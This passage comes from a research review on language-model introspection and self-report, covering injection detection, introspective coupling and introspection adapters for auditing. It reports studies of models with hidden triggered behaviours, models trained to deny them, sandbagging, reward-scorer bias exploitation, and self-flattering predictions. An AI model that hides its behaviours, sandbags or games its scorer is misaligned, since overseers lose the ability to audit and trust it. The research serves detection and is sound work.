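In one kind of experiment, researchers use a model's own activations to label sentences. They might take sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", measure the model's activations along some direction for each, and label each sentence 0 or 1 depending on which half of the range it falls in. They then show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. The model seems to need access to its activations to do this, since the labels come from them.

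Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's representations of the input words before the first layer. These classifiers matched or beat the models' accuracy. The researchers also derived labels from an arbitrary direction, found by training a probe on randomly permuted labels. These new labels still came from the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell to about that of always giving the more common label.

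In a related experiment, models had to choose one of three levels to describe how strongly they held a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome.

| Judging how strongly the model held the true belief | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 46% correct | 48% correct |
| Classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" | 50% correct | 57% correct |

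The classifier did not learn to detect the conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect it relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

This criticism does not apply to the learned-weights experiment, because a classifier given only "Prometheus", "hotel" and "street noise" could not recover a random weight. The untrained models are a version of that control.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect the injection of a concept into their activations or only notice that something is odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and had to mention it in every response. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the trials with an obsessive prompt. When the researchers let models answer that someone had manipulated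 the prompt, the models still couldn't distinguish the two cases. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B attributed 40% of real injections to injection and 38% to the prompt.

Singh and colleagues tested open models because outsiders can't alter the activations of the Claude models that Lindsey used, and the Claude models might do better. A model could also notice a state but mistake its source. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model that genuinely monitors its states could represent their contents without knowing how those contents got there. Their result still weakens the claim that the models recognise an intervention, because a general sensitivity to odd contexts would produce the same answers.

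### A circuit for reporting a change

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task to meet some of these objections. The prompt lists ten candidate tokens with labels. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The text is identical in every trial, so the model can't learn the answer by reading. The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the injection from what it has just written.

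| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Correct "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among ten positions would give 10%. These figures average over six ways of labelling the tokens, and some labellings gave much worse results. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

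Zou and colleagues then found two small groups of attention heads that contribute to the report. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any change. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without an injection tends to make the model answer "none". One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the second position.

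When a candidate token was replaced with the concept word itself, without any injection, the models did not reliably pick out that position. Unusual text alone therefore doesn't explain their success, which partly answers the claim that models only notice oddity. Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count detecting a change inside the network as introspective access if the report depends internally on the change and doesn't merely translate it into a word.

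Whether this counts as introspective access depends on the definition. The gate heads could simply implement a rule, spread over 32 components, that outputs "my activations were altered". Singh and colleagues would want evidence that other parts of the network use the signal as information about the model's processing, for example to lower its confidence in an answer. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. The models scored below chance on random vectors of the same size.

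The ability can vanish under less favourable conditions. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internals of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 at distinguishing real changes from sham ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations did contain the information, since a probe reading them detected the change with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly, even for directions it had not seen in training.

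Qwen2.5 7B showed a hint of partial access. It always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but it stated lower confidence in that answer when something had, enough for a score of 0.647. Ferrara attributes the failure to the step that turns internal states into words. If that is right, asking whether a model "has access" to a learned function is too coarse, because the function may be available to the network but not used in answering a particular question.

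### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

These experiments test whether a model notices a brief disturbance. An auditor is more likely to ask about lasting tendencies, for which the evidence of introspective access is weakest. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including whether they gave in to pressure from users, cheated on tasks or lied. They then asked the models to predict how often they would behave in these ways under different conditions, and compared the answers with predictions that required no self-knowledge.

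| What the predictor had to go on | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same question about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, a different model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same question about AI agents in general |

When models predicted their own behaviour with the exact questions in view, each model's predictions correlated almost as well with other models' measured behaviour as with its own, with a difference of only 0.02. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models estimated their own rates as 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general.

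If the models all behaved alike, they might have had little to report about themselves. On tests of plain ability, they largely did behave alike. They found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to 97% of the measurable variation was specific to a model, but the models still predicted themselves poorly. They may have failed because these tests involve long interactions, and a model that saw only the opening would have found the rest hard to foresee.

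A general theory of AI assistants can't explain the reports of learned weights, because it doesn't imply that Prometheus gives noise a weight of −80. Something about the particular training must have influenced the reports. But the contrast between the two results fits the learned-description account rather well. Thousands of examples of one kind of choice, all consistent with the same five weights, might easily teach a model a fact about those weights. A tendency to give in to users has no such uniform source. If models had access to whatever drives their behaviour, it is less obvious why they could describe it for choices made on behalf of invented hotel guests but not for their own everyday conduct. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

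### How ordinary training can produce a correct self-report

The learned-description account requires that training a model on a behaviour can also teach it to describe that behaviour, without any training on descriptions. Naphade and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale. They trained Qwen3 8B on 500 ordinary questions to use a particular label, drawn from 50 random labels, as the first or second word of its reply. They never trained it on questions about itself. Afterwards they gave it a prompt and asked, "What will my first word likely be?" The model had become better at naming the right label, for both first and second words.

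Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to treat its answers to a prompt as answers to questions about that prompt. A side effect of the kind Plunkett and colleagues describe would look like this. Training strengthens a link between a prompt and a word, and the model then uses the same link when asked about its own behaviour.

The model may not have been predicting its own behavior at all. The researchers restricted its output to the 50 labels, so a model that ignored the question about itself and carried out its trained task would still produce the right label. Asking which word a different assistant would start with would help test this, because a model that ignores the question would name its own label there too. The hotel weights are harder to explain this way, since a model carrying out its trained task would choose a hotel instead of writing five numbers.

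The demonstration also shows that the accounts can differ very little. If one link between prompt and word produces both the behaviour and the report, then the report is grounded in that link, and changing the link would change both. But this would not show that the model represents the link as a fact about itself. The claim that a model stores a separate description of the function is stronger, and no experiment has yet shown a model using such a description for a learned function.

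### Knowing oneself by inference

Human self-explanations are an imperfect standard for judging those of models. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misstate the causes of their own behaviour, and that outsiders guessing at the causes tend to give the same explanations. On this view, someone who explains why they chose a pair of stockings is applying a common theory of why people choose things. *Strangers to Themselves* found a similar pattern in models. Later work found people more accurate, including a study of home buyers whose stated weights correlated at about .80 with their choices, so the ability to explain one's own choices seems to depend on the task.

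Some philosophers think that even successful self-knowledge is inferential. Singh and colleagues cite Peter Carruthers, who holds that people learn their own attitudes through the same kind of interpretation they apply to others. They also cite Alex Byrne, who holds that a person answers "Do I believe that it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain, without having to inspect a belief. Singh and colleagues criticize the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states, and they accept that inferential self-knowledge is easier to achieve.

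Byrne's account fits learned functions well. A model could answer "How heavily are you weighting noise for Prometheus?" by considering how bad noise would be for Prometheus. If it uses the stored preference that also guides its choices, its answer will be right because of that preference, even though the model has not examined its own processing. It seems fair to call this knowledge. A description that training installed separately could also count as knowledge while it remains reliable, just as people know their blood type without sensing it.

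Whether a model's report would stay accurate if its behaviour changed matters more to an auditor than whether the report is called introspection. Some trained explanations do track later changes in behaviour. But further training can change a model's self-description as easily as it changes a preference, so this tracking alone can't distinguish introspective access from learned self-description.

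A cleaner test would compare the errors in a model's reports with the errors in its choices. GPT-4o's choices matched the target weights at .84, so its learned weights differed somewhat from the ones that generated its training data. Reports should share those errors if they come from the state behind the choices, and make different errors if they come from a separate description learned from the same data. Common-sense preferences could push the choices and the reports in the same direction, so the test also needs a second copy of the model, trained on the same choices from a different random start, for comparison. This would apply the grammar study's test to a learned function, and it requires no access to the network's internals.

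The experiments below would give different results under the two accounts, with Prometheus's weight of −80 for noise as the example.

| Experiment | If the model consults the state behind its choices | If it recalls a separate description | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train twin copies on the same choices and compare their reports where their learned weights differ | Each copy's reports fit its own choices better than its twin's | Each copy's reports fit both sets of choices equally well | The twins may learn nearly identical weights |
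| Add a vector that makes the model tolerate noise, with no further training | The reported weight moves towards zero | The report stays near −80 | The vector may change the wording of the report directly |
| Train the model on documents that say Prometheus loves noise, and keep only copies whose choices stay the same | The report stays near −80 | The report becomes positive | A model with access may still repeat what it has read |
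| Switch off the components that make its choices depend on noise | The report loses the weight too | The report stays near −80 | The damage may spoil all reports, so the researcher should also ask about another character |
| Block the effect of noise in one decision only, then ask about that decision | The report for that decision falls towards zero if the model monitors its decisions, but stays near −80 if it only looks up the shared preference | The report stays near −80 | The model may infer the change from its own choice |

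## Training models to describe themselves, and judging the result

Most of the reports discussed so far came from models that nobody had trained to describe themselves. Training on correct self-descriptions might improve such reports, but someone has to write those descriptions first, and a researcher who already knows what a model has learned has little reason to ask it. The training can also fail in a way that is hard to notice, because a model may learn what a good description looks like, such as five plausible weights for a hotel guest, without learning to describe itself accurately.

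Because researchers lack correct descriptions of what a model does, they either implant a behaviour they chose or measure the model's behaviour and write the description from the measurements.

### Training on weights the experimenters chose

Plunkett and colleagues knew the target weights of their 100 fictional agents because they had drawn them at random. They first measured how well GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported the weights the models had learned. They then trained each model on 50 more examples, each pairing the usual request for a report on a different agent with that agent's target weights. Afterward they asked for reports on the other 50 agents, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

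In a further experiment, they trained the models on reports for all 100 agents and tested them on 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had not been trained on these new agents' choices, so they relied on whatever preferences they already had.

| Correlation of reported weights with the weights behind the choices | Before report training | After report training |
|---|---|---|
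| Implanted preferences, GPT-4o | .54 | .74 |
| Implanted preferences, GPT-4o-mini | .50 | .75 |
| Existing preferences, GPT-4o | .46 | .71 |
| Existing preferences, GPT-4o-mini | .40 | .70 |

After training, the scores approach .80, which Plunkett and colleagues report as the highest correlation found in people. But that figure comes from home buyers, many of whom had considered only one attribute.

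The descriptions used in this training were slightly false because they gave the target weights, which the models' choices matched only at .84 and .87. Plunkett and colleagues chose the targets deliberately because they suspected that the differences came from common-sense preferences, and they did not want the training to succeed by teaching the models to report those preferences.

This choice makes the first result harder to interpret. A model that reported every target perfectly and ignored its own choices would score .84 or .87, higher than either model did. If the reports are related to the learned weights only through the targets, then

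corr(report, learned) = corr(report, target) × corr(target, learned)

For GPT-4o, this gives .74 = .88 × .84. If its reports match the targets at about .88, they reflect none of the ways the model departed from its training data. A lower match would mean they reflect some of those departures.

For the new agents, the models have no targets to copy, but common sense can guide both their choices and their reports. The training may also have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly. A useful control would be to have the trained GPT-4o report the weights behind GPT-4o-mini's choices. If it did so about as well as GPT-4o-mini does, self-knowledge would explain little of the improvement.

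### Descriptions written from measurements

When nobody has implanted the behaviour, interpretability tools can supply the correct answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for three kinds of question:

- What does a direction in the activations represent? If it is strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". To score a description, a second model uses it to predict where the direction will be active, and the researchers correlate these predictions with the real activity.
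- Would replacing an activation change the output? The researchers patch an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes and to what.
- Would removing part of the input change the output? The researchers add "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, then compare the model's answers with and without the hint.

They trained models to give these answers in words. They kept the model under study frozen and fine-tuned a copy to describe it, which they acknowledge isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

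The table shows how often the explanation was exactly right, including the new output.

| Question and model described | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation, Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Replaced activation, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removed hint, Qwen3 8B | 62.7% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| Removed hint, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% | 21.0% |

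Each model predicted the effects of replacing its own activations better than the other model did. But much of each model's score didn't depend on reading the activation. When the researchers withheld the activation from the explainer, Qwen's score fell only to 59.9% and Llama's to 45.2%. In half of the cases, the replacement hadn't changed the model's answer, so an explainer could succeed by predicting the ordinary answer.

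On hints, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, and training did not raise Llama's score. But each model explained itself better than it explained the other. A stronger explainer or an easier target could not produce that pattern alone, so models probably have some advantage in explaining themselves, though a difference in ability can outweigh it.

The descriptions of directions suggest that this advantage comes from having activations in a similar format. For directions in Llama 3.1 8B, predictions based on the model's own descriptions correlated with the real activity at 0.451. Descriptions by its immediate predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did practically as well (0.446), while those by Qwen3 8B reached 0.406. With whole activations instead of single directions, the scores were 0.497, 0.493 and 0.211. Llama 3.1 70B, about nine times larger, scored only 0.126 on whole activations,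 but 0.338 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Because a closely related model shares the format, a model's advantage over Qwen is weak evidence of access that only the model itself has.

The format is still useful in practice. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score at describing its own directions, compared with 35% for Qwen. Its descriptions also predicted activity more accurately than the labels used to train it, which scored 0.433.

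### Reports that follow the current model

Training a model to describe itself also changes the model. If researchers write the descriptions before training, those descriptions fit an earlier version of the model by the time training ends. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained model describes that earlier version or the current one.

They worked mainly with Qwen3 8B and the same kind of hint question. They recorded the original model's answers with and without each hint and wrote explanations from them, such as "would change to B". They then trained the model on these explanations, with a penalty for changing its answers, but the answers changed anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. The explanation it was trained to give, that removing the hint would change its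 answer, is no longer true.

The trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, although every training example described the original. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases. This figure was 82% on a task about judging who was in the wrong in Reddit stories and 63% on one about refusing requests. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling. The untrained model's explanations of its own behaviour were correct only 14% to 18% of the time on the three tasks.

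To check whether the new behaviour was easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on explanations of that behaviour. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% the changed model achieved when describing its own behaviour.

The effect depends on how the training is done.

| What the researchers varied | Coupling appeared | Coupling did not appear |
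|---|---|---|
| Weight of the penalty for changing answers | About 0.005 or more | No penalty, where explanations fitted the original model better |
| Share of explanations true of the model at that moment | 70% or more | 60% or less, where explanations became poor altogether |
| Share of explanations taken from Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen | Every share, including 100% | |
| Width of the LoRA adapter | 96 or more | 80 or less |
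| Learning rate | Higher rates, with a growing effect | 0.000005 |

Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the training explanations must stay mostly true of the model as it changes. The first two rows support this. But explanations of Llama's behaviour agree with explanations of Qwen's only 53% of the time, and coupling persisted after training on the Llama explanations, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The 70% threshold came from an experiment with randomly chosen wrong answers, so it may not apply to another model's systematic ones. High learning rates also strengthened the effect while greatly changing the model's behaviour, which the researchers acknowledge is evidence against their hypothesis.

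The adapter result matters for other experiments on learned functions because they often use much narrower adapters. Atkinson and colleagues' main adapter, for example, had a width of 8. Coupling found after full fine-tuning may not carry over to such narrow adapters.

There is also evidence that the explanations are grounded in the computation behind the answers. The researchers patched activations between pairs of questions and measured how far each patch moved the answer and the explanation. Across positions in the network, the two effects correlated at 0.89 in the coupled model, 0.53 in the model trained without a penalty, and 0.20 in the original model. The evidence is more mixed for the answer the model would give without the hint, where patches moved the answer and the explanation together in only one of the two directions tested.

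The model could also explain behaviour it had learned from other data. During the explanation training, Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense science questions full of invented terms, without explaining those answers. It explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of these questions and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model given the explanation training without the nonsense questions described this behaviour only at chance level.

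In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) argues that outdated labels should have the opposite effect. If a label describes a state that no longer occurs, a model can predict it only from clues in the text, so the training encourages guessing. Geiping trained models to report states such as which of a layer's subnetworks had ranked highest for a given word, and took every label from the model's current state. When those states changed during training, the models mostly reported the new ones.

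The two results are compatible if most of the outdated labels are still correct. In Guo and colleagues' main run, about 86% of the model's behaviour still matched the original, so its current behaviour was still a good predictor of the labels. But this doesn't explain the success with Llama's labels.

Nobody has shown introspective coupling for a stated function such as "x + 14", which has to cover inputs that the question doesn't mention. In the coupling experiments, the question contains the whole input, so the model may work out what it would answer without the hint and report that, which is the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of task.

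### One adapter for many models

Researchers can also train a reporter on many models whose behaviour they chose. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a base model. Each version kept mentioning its own topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. Using 4,660 of these versions, they trained a single LoRA adapter to make each version it was added to name the right topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" They call this diff interpretation tuning, since the adapter interprets the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

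On the 100 remaining versions of Qwen3 4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The questions did not contain the secret code. The adapter scored almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

However, an adapter trained on one kind of learning did not transfer to another. The researchers trained a second adapter to state the headline behind a set of news stories, which it did well, scoring 4.22. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored only 1.22 on topics. An adapter also failed to learn to name the secret codes, and in five models it recovered none of the 100 it was tested on.

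Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B and to eight categories of behaviour, including hidden triggers, harmful roles and rules of thumb such as always choosing the cheapest home. They call the result an introspection adapter. In a second training stage, a judge model scored the adapter's reports, and the researchers trained the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than invented ones.

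Adapters trained on more categories of behaviour were more accurate. With Qwen3 14B, adapters trained on one category correctly described 20.5% of new behaviours from the training categories, and an adapter trained on seven described 64.4%. In a separate comparison, accuracy also rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. But accuracy on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they have learned to deny, rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% as the number of categories increased, and then levelled off.

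The larger Llama adapter did better on AuditBench. An AI investigator using it identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The investigator made ten guesses per model and succeeded if at least one was correct. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. On a model trained to exploit dozens of biases in the system that scored its answers, it revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, but never their common aim of getting high scores.

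False reports are the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter on two models that deliberately underperform, a behaviour called sandbagging. The adapter claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its replies, but also in 15.8% of replies from comparable models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such reply raises the probability only to about 19%:

0.1 × 0.330 / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

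Asking many times helps less than one might expect, because an adapter that tends to make this claim will repeat it.

Kutsyk and Zieliński independently tested introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviours in Qwen3 14B. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. Where the adapter missed the real behaviour, it still named a wrong one more than 95% of the time.

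Their alternative trains a separate adapter for each model and needs no correct descriptions. They average the model's activations on its fine-tuning data, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and treat the resulting direction as the learned behaviour. They then train an adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The method identified all seven behaviours and produced about half as many false reports. A random direction produced no correct reports. An auditor needs the fine-tuning data to use this method, and could read that data instead. But the reports included broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the data, and they tracked the model's acquisition of the behaviour.

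### Self-knowledge or an outside reader

Shenoy and colleagues think that introspection adapters bring out an ability the models already have. Their best evidence is that very simple adapters still help. An adapter of width 1 on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and even one constant vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. That vector is the same for every model, so the information about a particular model's behaviours has to come from the model itself.

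But a model can contain information that it cannot use, as the work on probes shows. The adapter might translate traces of fine-tuning into words, as an outside reader would. Some of its mistakes look like those of a reader who has seen a limited set of cases. It often described the two sandbagging models as answering some subject wrongly unless given a password, which was how the sandbagging models in the adapter's training data behaved. Adding harmless roles to that data lowered the adapter's average rate of reporting harmful behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%.

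Another experiment, by Shenoy and colleagues, gives each account some support. They tested two behaviours that the adapter had never learned to report. It described them 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers implanted the behaviours after training the adapter, and 8% and 10% of the time when the behaviours were already in the base model during that training. The adapter seems to rely partly on how a model differs from its base, but not entirely, since neither model had ever reported its behaviour without the adapter.

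This dispute matters less for grounding than it seems to, because the same fine-tuning change can cause both the behaviour and the adapter's report, whether the model or the adapter does the reading. The dispute does affect what an auditor may conclude about the model alone. A correct report from a model with an adapter does not show that the model could have given it unaided, or that its earlier denial was a lie. Geiping treats introspection adapters as separate from the models they describe, and Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that theirs produce introspection in the strict sense.

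Another model trained to read a model's activations could still be an excellent auditing tool. To test fairly whether the original model contributes anything more, researchers could train a closely related model to read the original's activations, using the same descriptions. In Li and colleagues' experiment with directions, the related model did as well as the original.

### A checklist for trained reporters

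These checks apply whether the training changed the model itself or produced a removable adapter.

1. Measure the behaviour again after training. Plunkett and colleagues compared the trained models' reports with choices made before the report training, which assumes that the training left the choices alone. Fifty examples may well have done so. But when Guo and colleagues trained on thousands of explanations without a penalty, only about 54% of the model's behaviour still matched the original. Where the behaviour and the training descriptions disagree, check which one the report follows. With a removable adapter, measure the behaviour with the adapter off.

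2. Hold out whole kinds of function. A reporter trained on x + 5 and x − 11 should face x mod 3, and not just x + 14. Success on new topics told Goel and colleagues nothing about headlines. As Singh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability.

3. Include models with nothing to report. The share of false reports from these models determines how much a positive report is worth. Some should have had harmless fine-tuning, since a reporter might otherwise learn to treat any fine-tuning as suspicious.

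4. Train a different model on the same descriptions. The best choice is a close relative, because a distant one may fail only because its activations have another format. Also train a simple classifier that sees only the question. Geiping built a version of this into the training by giving less weight to examples that a lookup table could answer from the word alone.

5. Change the behaviour without supplying new descriptions, and see whether the report follows. The strictest version changes the internal state but leaves the text the same. Geiping found such cases where tiny rounding differences changed which subnetwork ranked first. The models usually named one of the two candidates, but could only guess which had won, so their reports did not follow the state to that level of detail.

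6. Test for a common cause, since new training can alter the behaviour and the report separately. Patching, or the comparison of adapter components that Atkinson and colleagues devised, can help to rule this out.
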